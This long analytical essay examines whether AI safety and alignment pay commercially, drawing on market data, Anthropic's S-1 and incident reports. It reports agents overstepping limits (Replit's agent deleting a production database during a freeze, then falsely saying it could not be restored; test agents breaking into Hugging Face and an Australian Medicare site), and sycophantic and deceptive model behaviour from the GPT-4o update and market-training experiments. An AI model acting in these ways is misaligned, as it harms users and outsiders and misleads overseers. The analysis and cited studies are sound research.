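Closer analysis of the download data could help separate political motives from trust. If politics explained most of the surge, downloads should have risen much more in Democratic-voting American states than in Republican-voting ones, and hardly at all in countries where few people follow American politics. If people were worried about surveillance, those who used chatbots for private matters should have been the most likely to switch.

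### Developers that gained users without a safer reputation

If buyers generally prefer the developer with the safer reputation, developers without one should struggle to gain ground. Several have done well.

Google's Gemini gained far more of the consumer market than Claude in the months before the Pentagon dispute. According to app-tracking figures in Digiday, Gemini's share of use among the seven largest chatbot apps in the US rose from 13% in August 2025 to 25% in February 2026, while Claude's rose from 1.5% to 4%. Claude grew faster in proportion, but Gemini added nearly five times as many percentage points. Google can put Gemini in front of people who already use its phones, search engine and email, and it doesn't rely on a reputation for safety to sell it.

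SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is a more striking case. In July 2025, its chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts on X. Fewer than 2% of the businesses on Ramp paid the company in February 2026, but 6.3% did in October. In October alone, its share rose by 2.2 percentage points, twice as much as Anthropic's. Kharazian credits a good coding product, a popular consumer agent and plenty of computing power. He and others attribute Anthropic's rise to much the same advantages.

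SpaceXAI may have improved its safeguards since 2025, and a company that uses Grok to write code may not care what an earlier version posted on social media. SpaceXAI's share is also still small, and a worse reputation could have slowed its growth. But a bad reputation didn't stop thousands of companies from becoming customers. (Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 businesses, and 6.3% of that is over 5,000.) Kharazian also saw no evidence that the political ties of its owner, Elon Musk, would put businesses off, although investors had marked the company down for them after an election.

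OpenClaw, the open-source agent, also spread among consumers despite public warnings about its security. Cheap open models have had less success with businesses. Ramp estimates that in August only 6.4% of businesses that paid for AI used the platforms through which it tracks such models. This might reflect distrust, but it could also mean that most companies find it easier to buy a finished product.

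Safeguards against misuse give some of Anthropic's customers a reason to go elsewhere, because stricter enforcement would exclude them. Anthropic estimates in its S-1 that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That is roughly ten times the value of the Pentagon contract. Many of these customers may have done nothing dangerous, since reselling access could also break commercial terms. Still, Anthropic warns investors that its revenue and growth may suffer as it gets better at enforcing its rules.

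### Why advertising safety might backfire

Airlines compete on fares, timetables and legroom, and seldom advertise that their planes are less likely to crash. A common explanation is that such an advertisement would remind passengers that planes do crash. Some might then switch airlines, but others would take the train. If the same is true of AI, a developer that talks about safety may frighten customers away from agents altogether.

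Such advertising is more likely to be a mistake for a developer with a large market share. Suppose a campaign about the dangers of AI agents stops one buyer in ten from buying any. To sell as much as before, a developer with 10% of the market needs to reach 11.1%, a gain of 1.1 points, while a developer with 44% needs to reach 48.9%, a gain of almost five points. When a small developer runs the campaign, its larger rivals lose most of the sales. By this reasoning, talking about danger suited Anthropic better in 2025, when it had few customers, than it does now.

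The comparison with airlines is imperfect, though, because regulators hold airlines to strict common standards and passengers tend to assume that any large airline is safe enough. That may leave little difference to advertise. Buyers of AI agents have no such assurance. They already read about agents that delete files or leak data, and a company choosing an agent for its customers' accounts has to consider the risks whether or not anyone advertises them. A developer that never mentions safety may seem careless to that company.

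Buyers' reactions also depend on who would be harmed. A plane crash kills the passengers, whereas many of the dangers Anthropic talks about would affect everyone. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that the company warns in its S-1 of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A business can take this warning seriously and still buy Claude, because refusing to buy it would hardly reduce the risk. It might even conclude that such a dangerous technology must be powerful enough to be useful. Businesses would probably react very differently to a warning that Claude might empty their own bank accounts.

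Investors don't seem to have been frightened either. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November, they opened 34% above their offering price, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. In a message that day, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as it needed to make its systems safe and would not bend to business or political pressure.

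But Anthropic doesn't talk about danger in the same way to everyone, presumably because such talk can put customers off. Mowshowitz, who read the S-1 closely, found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

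## Do customers leave after an agent misbehaves?

If people adopt agents because they trust them, the developer should lose customers after a well-publicised failure. But customers may be more likely to leave when an agent destroys their own data than when they read that it broke into a stranger's computers, which may shock them but does them no harm.

### The deleted database

Replit sells an agent that builds software for people who describe what they want in ordinary language. In July 2025 the agent deleted a customer's production database, which holds the live data that a working application depends on. The customer, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent to show him every change before making it. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), the agent then wrongly told him that he couldn't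 restore the data. He restored it by hand, but if he had believed the agent, he could have lost it permanently.

Replit clearly thought it could lose business after its agent deleted production data. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* reports that Lemkin asked on X "how could anyone on planet earth use it in production". Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and offered him a refund, according to SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025). The company quickly began to separate customers' development databases from their live ones, improved its tools for undoing changes, and developed a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

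The research firm Sacra has estimated Replit's run rate several times. The figures below come from Asplund's *Replit at $106M ARR*, *Replit at $253M ARR growing 2,352% YoY*, and *Replit passes $500M/year* (2026). The later growth rates assume that each estimate refers to the end of the month.

| Date | Run rate | Average monthly growth |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $106 million | 35% over the previous three months |
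| October 2025 | $253 million | 24% since June |
| December 2025 | $300 million | 9% since October |
| April 2026 | $525 million | 15% since December |

Replit's own figures are similar. Briefly's *Vibe coding startup Replit is projecting $1 billion in revenue* cites a report that the company's revenue had passed $150 million in September 2025 and later reached $240 million. In a summer 2025 memo to investors, Replit projected $1 billion by the end of 2027, and it later moved that date up to the end of 2026.

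Revenue more than doubled in the four months after the incident, so customers didn't leave in large numbers, but growth slowed. If Replit had kept growing by 35% a month, its run rate would have reached about $351 million by October, almost $100 million more than it did. The incident may not have caused any of this shortfall, because a company that grows by 35% a month is 36 times as large after a year, and hardly any company sustains that rate.

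A company can also grow fast while losing many customers. If it gains 35 new customers a month for every 100 it has, it grows by 35% a month when nobody leaves and by 25% when 10 of the 100 leave. Replit's totals would look much the same whether existing customers were leaving or new ones were arriving more slowly.

Replit's rival Lovable would be a useful comparison. It had a run rate of $100 million that summer and was growing by 36% a month, almost exactly as fast as Replit. If Lovable's growth slowed less than Replit's after July, the deletion would be one possible reason, although the two companies' products also changed during those months.

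Some of Replit's new business came from large companies such as Coinbase, Zillow and Mercedes-Benz, whose staff presumably heard about the incident. Asplund notes that they used Replit to build internal tools and prototypes. Losing a prototype is usually much less serious than losing paying customers' records. These companies may have learned from Lemkin's experience and kept the agent away from anything important, in which case the incident reduced delegation without reducing adoption.

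Failures that harm customers also seem to be common. AI contributed to a failure in live systems at 75% of organisations in the previous 12 months, according to Futurum's *The AI Stack*. Most of these failures were probably much less serious than Lemkin's, and AI may have been a minor cause of many. But customers who expect occasional failures from any supplier have little to gain by leaving after one.

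### The break-ins

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. In September, the Australian government announced that an OpenAI agent had gained access to files on a website for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

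Business Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reports that OpenAI began searching its records for similar cases after the attack on Hugging Face, and had alerted more than 100 organisations by early October. Not all of these cases were break-ins, since OpenAI also notified organisations whose websites an agent might have slowed down or otherwise affected, according to GeekWeek's *Kryzys bezpieczeństwa w OpenAI. Autonomiczne agenty wymknęły się spod kontroli*.

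OpenAI's sales still seem to have grown fast. The Business Times reported on 13 August that OpenAI's run rate had passed $40 billion, and on 29 September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its run rate grew by more than 70% in the third quarter and its run rate from businesses doubled. OpenAI also claimed 1.2 billion weekly users, up from about 900 million at the time of the Pentagon dispute.

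The $70 billion figure may be too high. OpenAI reportedly told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion for all of 2026. At a rate of $70 billion a year, the last quarter alone would bring in half of that, leaving $17.5 billion for the first nine months. That seems too little for a company whose revenue had passed a rate of $40 billion a year by August. But sales grew even if the true figure was much lower.

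Ramp's card and invoice data don't show businesses abandoning OpenAI either. In September, the share of businesses paying OpenAI rose by 1.12 percentage points, compared with 0.25 for Anthropic, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*. In October, the first full month after the Medicare announcement, OpenAI's share stayed flat while Anthropic's rose by 1.1 points, which might be a sign of damage. But OpenAI's existing customers were not cutting back, since Kharazian reports that spending on tokens grew that month by 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic.

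No large customer seems to have publicly cancelled a contract because of the break-ins. This is weak evidence that none left because of them, since companies rarely announce why they change suppliers.

### Why growth doesn't prove that an incident was free

The effect of the incidents on OpenAI's sales depends on how much it would have sold without them, which nobody knows. If its run rate rose from $40 billion to $60 billion but would otherwise have reached $63 billion, the incidents cost it $3 billion a year in sales, even though a graph of its revenue would show only the increase.

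New models make the comparison harder, because a better product could have brought in more customers than the incidents drove away. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, reported in August that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic among Ramp's customers. Kharazian attributed this to OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which developers increasingly preferred. He thought Anthropic's Fable 5 had disappointed, partly because of its price. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, less than two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

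Customers who want to leave may also take a while to do it. In an IBM survey of 1,000 senior executives, 71% said switching their main AI supplier would be difficult, according to Rallies' *IBM reveals 71% of firms can't switch AI vendors*. A bank that has connected one developer's agent to its internal systems has to rebuild and retest those connections before it can leave. If it decided in August to leave, its payments to the developer might not change until the following year.

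Kharazian has a different impression. Businesses that have seen the developers' contracts told him that these are not very restrictive, and Ramp's researchers find that switching between models is getting easier. The two accounts may describe different buyers, since a programmer can often change models within an afternoon. The lack of visible mass departures suggests that few buyers who can switch this easily wanted to leave, but it's too early to tell whether banks did.

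Customers who wanted to leave OpenAI also needed an alternative. Anthropic, its closest rival, disclosed its own breaches within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, so customers could not assume that Anthropic had done better. If they thought worse of both companies, neither would necessarily have lost business to the other.

Customers may have reasoned that the product they were paying for would not behave like the agents in these incidents. OpenAI was running those agents itself, and the one that broke into the Medicare website lacked the safeguards of its public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). This reasoning might be too optimistic, because the internal and public versions may share tendencies that the safeguards only hold back.

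Investors were warier of OpenAI than customers were. By December, it was struggling to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first seeking $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. But it had made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter, compared with Anthropic's $567 million, which would worry investors even without the agent break-ins. Anthropic had its own incidents and still completed the largest stock market listing on record.

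### What data breaches cost

Researchers have much better measurements for data breaches, in which outsiders steal information a company holds. One common method is the event study, which compares the change in a company's share price after an announcement with the change expected from the wider market's movement. Suppose a company's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market. If the market falls 1% on the day of the announcement, the shares should fall 1.2%. If they fall 3.3%, the remaining 2.1 percentage points are the "abnormal" loss, which researchers attribute to the news. They average this loss over many breaches so that the effects of other news about individual companies largely cancel out.

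*The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) estimated an average abnormal loss of 2.1% of market value within two days. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) found a smaller loss of about 0.6%, which was no longer statistically significant after a few more days. So the typical effect seems to be real but modest. For a company worth $1.4 trillion, as Anthropic was in early December, losses of this size would be $8 billion to $29 billion. That would justify a lot of safety work, although nobody knows whether percentages from much smaller companies apply to one this large.

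Share prices also fall because investors expect fines, lawsuits and repair bills, so a fall doesn't necessarily mean that customers left. Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika (2018) studied customers more directly in *The Effect of a Data Breach Announcement on Customer Behavior*, using a retailer's purchase records. Customers spent less after the announcement, but some moved to the retailer's other sales channels, which the breach had not affected. Those who had shopped with the retailer most were more forgiving. Replit's customers could have similarly kept the agent for prototypes and run their live systems elsewhere.

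Some companies lose far more than the average. Cyprus Mail lists several Australian breaches, including those at the telecoms company Optus, which affected 9.5 million customers, and the health insurer Medibank, which affected 9.7 million people. Both companies are still among the largest in their industries. But MediSecure, which handled electronic prescriptions, went into administration after a breach exposed 12.9 million people's information. A company with one product that depends on confidentiality may be much more vulnerable than one with many products and customers who would find it inconvenient to leave.

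Data breaches mostly harm a company's own customers, so they resemble the Replit incident more than the attack on Hugging Face. If customers react only modestly when a company loses their own data, they will probably react even less when its agent harms strangers. But a data breach usually shows that a company failed to keep criminals out, while a misbehaving agent gives customers reason to doubt the product itself.

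Researchers can now apply the method to an AI developer, because Anthropic's shares began trading in November. They could also study how its share price moves when a competitor's agent causes harm. A fall would suggest that investors expect the whole industry to suffer, and a rise would suggest that they expect customers to switch to Anthropic.

### Who pays for harm to outsiders?

The law might punish a developer for harming outsiders even if customers don't. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $2 million a year and prevents an average of $5 million in harm to outsiders, for a net gain to society of $3 million. If the developer expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm, the precaution saves it $1 million, so it would lose money by taking the precaution. To break even, it would have to expect to pay for 40% of the harm.

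Several things keep that percentage down. One is that the victim may never learn what happened, and so never complain. An OpenAI agent entered the Medicare website on 19 June 2026, and the Australian agency that runs the site didn't notice. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, but it didn't tell the agency until 10 September, in an email to an inbox for security tips from the public.

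This gives developers a reason not to investigate their agents thoroughly, because they would find more victims who might sue them. GeekWeek reports that OpenAI's review covers 50 petabytes of data and costs more than half a million dollars a day in computing power. At annual revenue of $35 billion, that is about 0.5% of the company's daily revenue, so OpenAI may worry more about possible lawsuits than about the cost of searching. If the law imposed heavy damages for harm but no duty to look for it or report it, some developers would prefer not to look.

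A victim who does sue must show that the developer is legally responsible. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act gives prosecutors broad powers against people who gain unauthorised access to computers, but Congress wrote it to target intentional intruders. If an agent breaks in without being told to, a court may have to decide whose intention counts. In a civil case under a negligence rule, the victim would have to show that the developer took too little care. That is hard when the evidence is on the developer's computers and there are few accepted standards for testing agents. Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the damage even if it had been careful.

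It was clear to Hugging Face and the Australian government which company had been running the agent. Responsibility is harder to assign when customers use agents for their own purposes. In the earlier example, a building firm's agent pays a fraudster and leaves a supplier unpaid. The supplier can claim the money from the firm, which still owes it, but the firm can recover its loss from the developer only if its contract or the law allows it. Software companies often limit such claims in their contracts, sometimes to what the customer has paid them. A refund like the one Replit offered is worth much less than a lost database.

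A large customer could insist on more, such as having the developer cover third-party claims. It might well succeed, since Kharazian hears that business customers have the stronger negotiating position. But the concessions he describes are discounts. If customers use their bargaining power to get cheaper tokens rather than promises about accidents, contracts will do little to make safety profitable.

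Insurance could help, because an insurer that covers many developers has a reason to inspect them and charge the careless ones more. Careful developers would then save money immediately, even if customers never noticed their care. This would partly solve the problem of credence goods, because the insurer would do the checking that individual customers can't.

Such insurance hardly exists for the largest risks. According to CBS News, Anthropic concedes in its S-1 that it may not be able to insure itself adequately, and that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity and expertise to cover a catastrophe. Insurers also have little claims history to use in setting premiums, so they may struggle to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

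Anthropic could pay large claims itself, since it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A start-up with $5 million in the bank can lose no more than that, whether its agent causes $10 million of damage or $10 billion. Liability therefore gives small developers less reason to prevent the worst accidents, unless the law makes them carry insurance or hold money in reserve.

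So far, the known consequences for OpenAI have been mostly indirect. It paused some of its training and paid for the review of its records. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that the company also apologised to Australia and set up a task force there. Unlike damages, these consequences don't depend much on how much harm the victims suffered.

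### Accidents at other companies

Anthropic warns in its S-1 that a safety lapse would hurt it disproportionately. This makes sense if some customers pay extra for its reputation for being careful, because a lapse would remove their reason to. Two customers also provide about a fifth of its revenue, according to The New Republic, so it could lose a lot of money if they left, even if thousands of smaller customers stayed. Anthropic adds that it might have to withdraw or retrain a released model "at significant expense".

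The July disclosure isn't a clear test of this warning. Businesses on Ramp spent 13% less on Anthropic's tokens in September, but the complaints about its models and data retention explain the timing at least as well.

Anthropic also warns investors about accidents it has no part in. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the company's warning that a serious incident at any leading developer could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry" and provoke sweeping regulation. Companies list even unlikely risks in investor filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks such an incident is.

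A shared reputation weakens each developer's reason to be careful. Suppose an accident costs the industry $10 billion in sales, spread in proportion to market share. If a developer with 30% of the market causes it, that developer loses $3 billion and its competitors lose the other $7 billion. Because it bears only part of the loss, it will spend less on preventing accidents than would be best for the industry as a whole. Being careful also can't fully protect its sales, because a careless competitor can still damage them.

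When customers blame the technology for one developer's accident, careful developers have a commercial reason to support common standards. American nuclear operators reached a similar conclusion after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and set up an organisation to inspect one another's plants. But a developer may also hope to gain from a competitor's accident if customers blame only the competitor. Which effect is stronger presumably depends on how different the developers seem to customers.

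Businesses' total spending on tokens stalled after the incidents. On Ramp, it rose by 42% in July but by only 1.5% over August and September together. Companies used more tokens and paid less for each one, which fits Kharazian's explanation that falling prices held spending back. If fear of agents had caused the stall, token use should have fallen. The share of businesses paying for AI also kept rising, by 0.40 percentage points in August, 0.62 in September and about 1 in October.

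Companies might have responded by supervising agents more closely instead of giving them up, but the drop in weekend use is weak evidence of this. Unattended agents can run at weekends, and Sunday's share of token use on Ramp fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The later figure is about the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card payments, so most AI use probably still takes place while employees are at work. The incidents can't explain a decline that took place over most of a year, and an influx of office workers who use AI only on weekdays would also lower Sunday's share.

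The clearest damage to the whole industry is political. In Australia, the Medicare breach led to a government task force and a review, and it strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law it plans to introduce in 2027. If the law applies to every developer, OpenAI's competitors will have to meet its requirements too, even if their agents never accessed an Australian website.

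## Do users reward agents that serve them or agents that please them?

People who keep using an agent after an accident may only be tolerating its faults, but the claim that alignment pays would be weaker still if they liked some of them. They may like sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. If flattery brings people back, a developer that trains it away may lose customers by making its product better aligned.

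Most of the evidence is about chatbots that give advice. But an agent could similarly please its user by praising a bad plan before carrying it out, or by reporting that a job went well when it didn't.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update made the model more sycophantic. Training makes the model more likely to produce responses that score well, and the scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

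OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

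For the New York Times report *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that test users had preferred the responses of one candidate version of ChatGPT to those of the others and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected that this version was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

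Complaints began as soon as everyone had the update. When one user mockingly proposed a café that would serve soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. In its first explanation, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) on its user forum, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

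The version that won the A/B test therefore lasted only a few days in public. This is only limited evidence that users punish flattery, because the people who complained on social media may not have been typical. They could also share the most ridiculous answers with each other, whereas each test user saw only her own conversations. The March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering, which included the March one. OpenAI kept that version because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier ones. Users had complained much less about it, perhaps because its flattery was less obvious.

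In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed the removal within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for the old model. According to OpenAI (2026), some of them needed more time to move tasks such as creative brainstorming to another model. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure in its history. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

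OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). This figure understates its appeal, because OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Some people were attached enough to start building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). They may have missed its warmth or familiar style more than its flattery, though, and a model can be warm without praising people's bad ideas.

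### Experiments on flattering advice

Experiments can separate flattery from the other things people liked about GPT-4o. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common flattery is. They gave 11 models thousands of requests for advice, and the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

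The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, 1,605 people imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot sided with half of them and against the other half.

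People rated the flattering responses 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the experiments that varied only the AI's responses, they trusted the flattering model's ability 6% to 8% more and its morals 6% to 9% more. They were also 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions. But flattery made them worse at judging their own behaviour. In the live conversations, it left people 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends.

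A general distrust of AI didn't protect people from its flattery. In one experiment, some participants believed a person had written the reply and others believed an AI had. The second group trusted the writer less, but the flattery swayed their view of the dispute about as much.

These results have several limits. Participants said they intended to return, but nobody checked whether they did. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot for comparison. An earlier version of the same paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows that the critical chatbot in the live conversations was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants had probably behaved well in the conflicts they described, so the chatbot was wrong about them and deserved less trust. Part of the difference may therefore come from people's dislike of unfair criticism.

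### How flattery separates trust from trustworthiness

Alignment work can pay through trust only if people trust an agent more when it behaves better. In these experiments, people trusted the chatbot more when it flattered them, even though its flattering responses were less likely to consider the other person's point of view. They didn't seem to notice this one-sidedness, and described the chatbot as objective, fair or honest about as often whether or not it flattered them.

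A developer that sees only its users' ratings can't tell whether it has made its agent more useful or more flattering. Suppose it tests several versions of an agent. Write *U* for how useful a version is and *F* for the extra liking that it wins through flattery, and suppose the two vary independently. Users give each version a rating of *U* + *F*. But flattery also does them harm, so the version's real value to them is *U* − *cF*, where *c* is the harm for each point of rating that flattery wins. The covariance of rating and real value, which is positive when the two tend to rise together, is

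Var(*U*) − *c* × Var(*F*),

where the variances measure how widely the versions differ in usefulness and in flattery. If both follow a bell curve, picking the highest-rated version helps users on average only when this number is positive. When *c* is 1 and the versions differ equally in both respects, the developer might as well pick one at random. When they differ more in flattery, the highest-rated version tends to be worse than a random one.

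This may be roughly what happened in April 2025. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI had already narrowed its candidates to the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Those versions probably differed little in usefulness, so how they made users feel could decide the test.

The problem can continue after release if people judge an assistant by how well it agrees with them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) builds this into a mathematical model of people and their personal assistants. The probability that someone uses her assistant is exp(−*γd*²), where *d* is the distance between her values and the assistant's estimate of them, and *γ* determines how sharply her use falls as that distance grows. The formula doesn't account for whether either of them is right, so if they match perfectly, she always uses the assistant,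 even when both have drifted away from the values of the society around them. The paper calls this a trust trap. The trap is assumed in the model, not observed, but it describes how a flattering assistant could keep a user whom it serves badly.

### Training models to win an audience

OpenAI didn't set out to make GPT-4o flattering. To see what happens when developers train models directly for commercial success, El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, built simulated markets in which models competed for customers, voters and readers. They took their title from an essay about how competition can make everybody worse off. For sales, the experiment worked as follows:

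1. A model reads the description of a real electronics product and writes competing sales pitches for it, under instructions to stay truthful.
2. Twenty simulated customers compare two pitches, comment on them and choose one. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, plays each customer with a different personality.
3. The researchers train the first model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also train it to predict the customers' comments.
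4. The trained model competes against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, and a third model checks the pitches for misrepresentation.

The models wrote election campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

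The detailed results are more mixed. The table shows them for Llama and Qwen, the two models the researchers trained using text feedback. An untrained model would win 50% of contests against itself.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
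| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is an increase from 2.28% to 2.60%. With one pitch per product, that is about three more deceptive pitches out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. The 6.3% sales figure means Llama won 56.3% of its contests. It comes from the training method without text feedback, under which deception rose by only 5.7%. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

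Qwen's social media posts are much stronger evidence. The number containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. But Llama's posts became more accurate and won more readers, so competition doesn't always make a model less honest. Dishonesty didn't always help either, since Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but sold hardly any better.

Simulated customers may not choose as people do. El and Zou checked this by showing real people pairs of Llama's sales pitches, and the people preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. However, nobody in either group bought anything. In one example, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. A real customer who received a case made of something else could return it and leave a bad review, but the simulation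 ends when the customer chooses a pitch. Voters and readers may never discover that a message misled them, so a test that stops at the first impression is more realistic for them.

These markets also separate the agent's user, the seller, from the customers it pleases. The agent serves the seller by bringing in the extra sales she wanted, unless customers complain or regulators punish her for deceptive marketing. Most of the harm falls on her customers, so she has little reason to pay for a more honest agent.

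### Does flattery lose its appeal?

A common reply is that flattery works only for a while. People stop valuing a friend's praise once they realise she praises everything, and they might tire of a flattering chatbot in the same way, though a study of a single conversation can't test this.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none, and followed them for three weeks. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it in 12 sessions. The neutral chatbot, which gave several points of view without taking sides, provides the comparison missing from the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

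Over the three weeks, people consistently found the flattering chatbot more helpful than the other two and felt better after talking to it. They also felt increasingly understood by it, and this feeling grew faster than it did with the neutral chatbot, although neither chatbot remembered earlier conversations. But they became less satisfied with their dealings with other people, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Few would have blamed the chatbot for this, so the developer probably wouldn't lose any customers over it.

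The study doesn't measure whether flattery keeps customers, because participants received a bonus for completing every session. About 16% of those with a chatbot didn't complete them all, with no significant difference between the three kinds of chatbot, but some people who would have left a commercial product may have stayed for the money. Three weeks may also be too short for the consequences of bad advice to appear. The topics included ending a friendship and neglecting sleep, and a person might not regret either until months later.

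In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three kinds of chatbot without labels and choose one to continue with. The flattering one was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. These people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. The other 45.4% preferred a neutral or challenging chatbot, which is a large potential market for a developer whose product doesn't flatter.

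A large developer such as OpenAI could test the reply properly by giving randomly chosen users a less flattering version of its agent for a year and comparing how many in each group cancel their subscriptions. Asking users several months later how the advice turned out would also help.

Flattery can become expensive for a company even if users never tire of it. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. They also describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use it more, but the result still shows that heavy use is poor evidence that a chatbot is good for its users.

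### Do measured results expose a flattering agent?

Companies may be harder to flatter than individuals, since they can measure what an agent achieves. An opinion article in Observer argues that business buyers value consistent behaviour because it lets their legal, compliance and engineering managers all approve a model. The article offers no data, but the reasoning is plausible. A company that uses an agent to answer customers' questions can count how many of them have to write again, and judge the agent by that rather than by how charming it was to the manager who set it up.

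Measuring results helps only if the company measures the right ones. A company that judges its marketing agent by sales will favour whichever agent sells most, and in simulations by El and Zou, the pressure to sell sometimes made models more deceptive. The company may then be satisfied while its customers are worse off. Buyers also listen to their staff, who may recommend an agent because they enjoy how agreeable it is.

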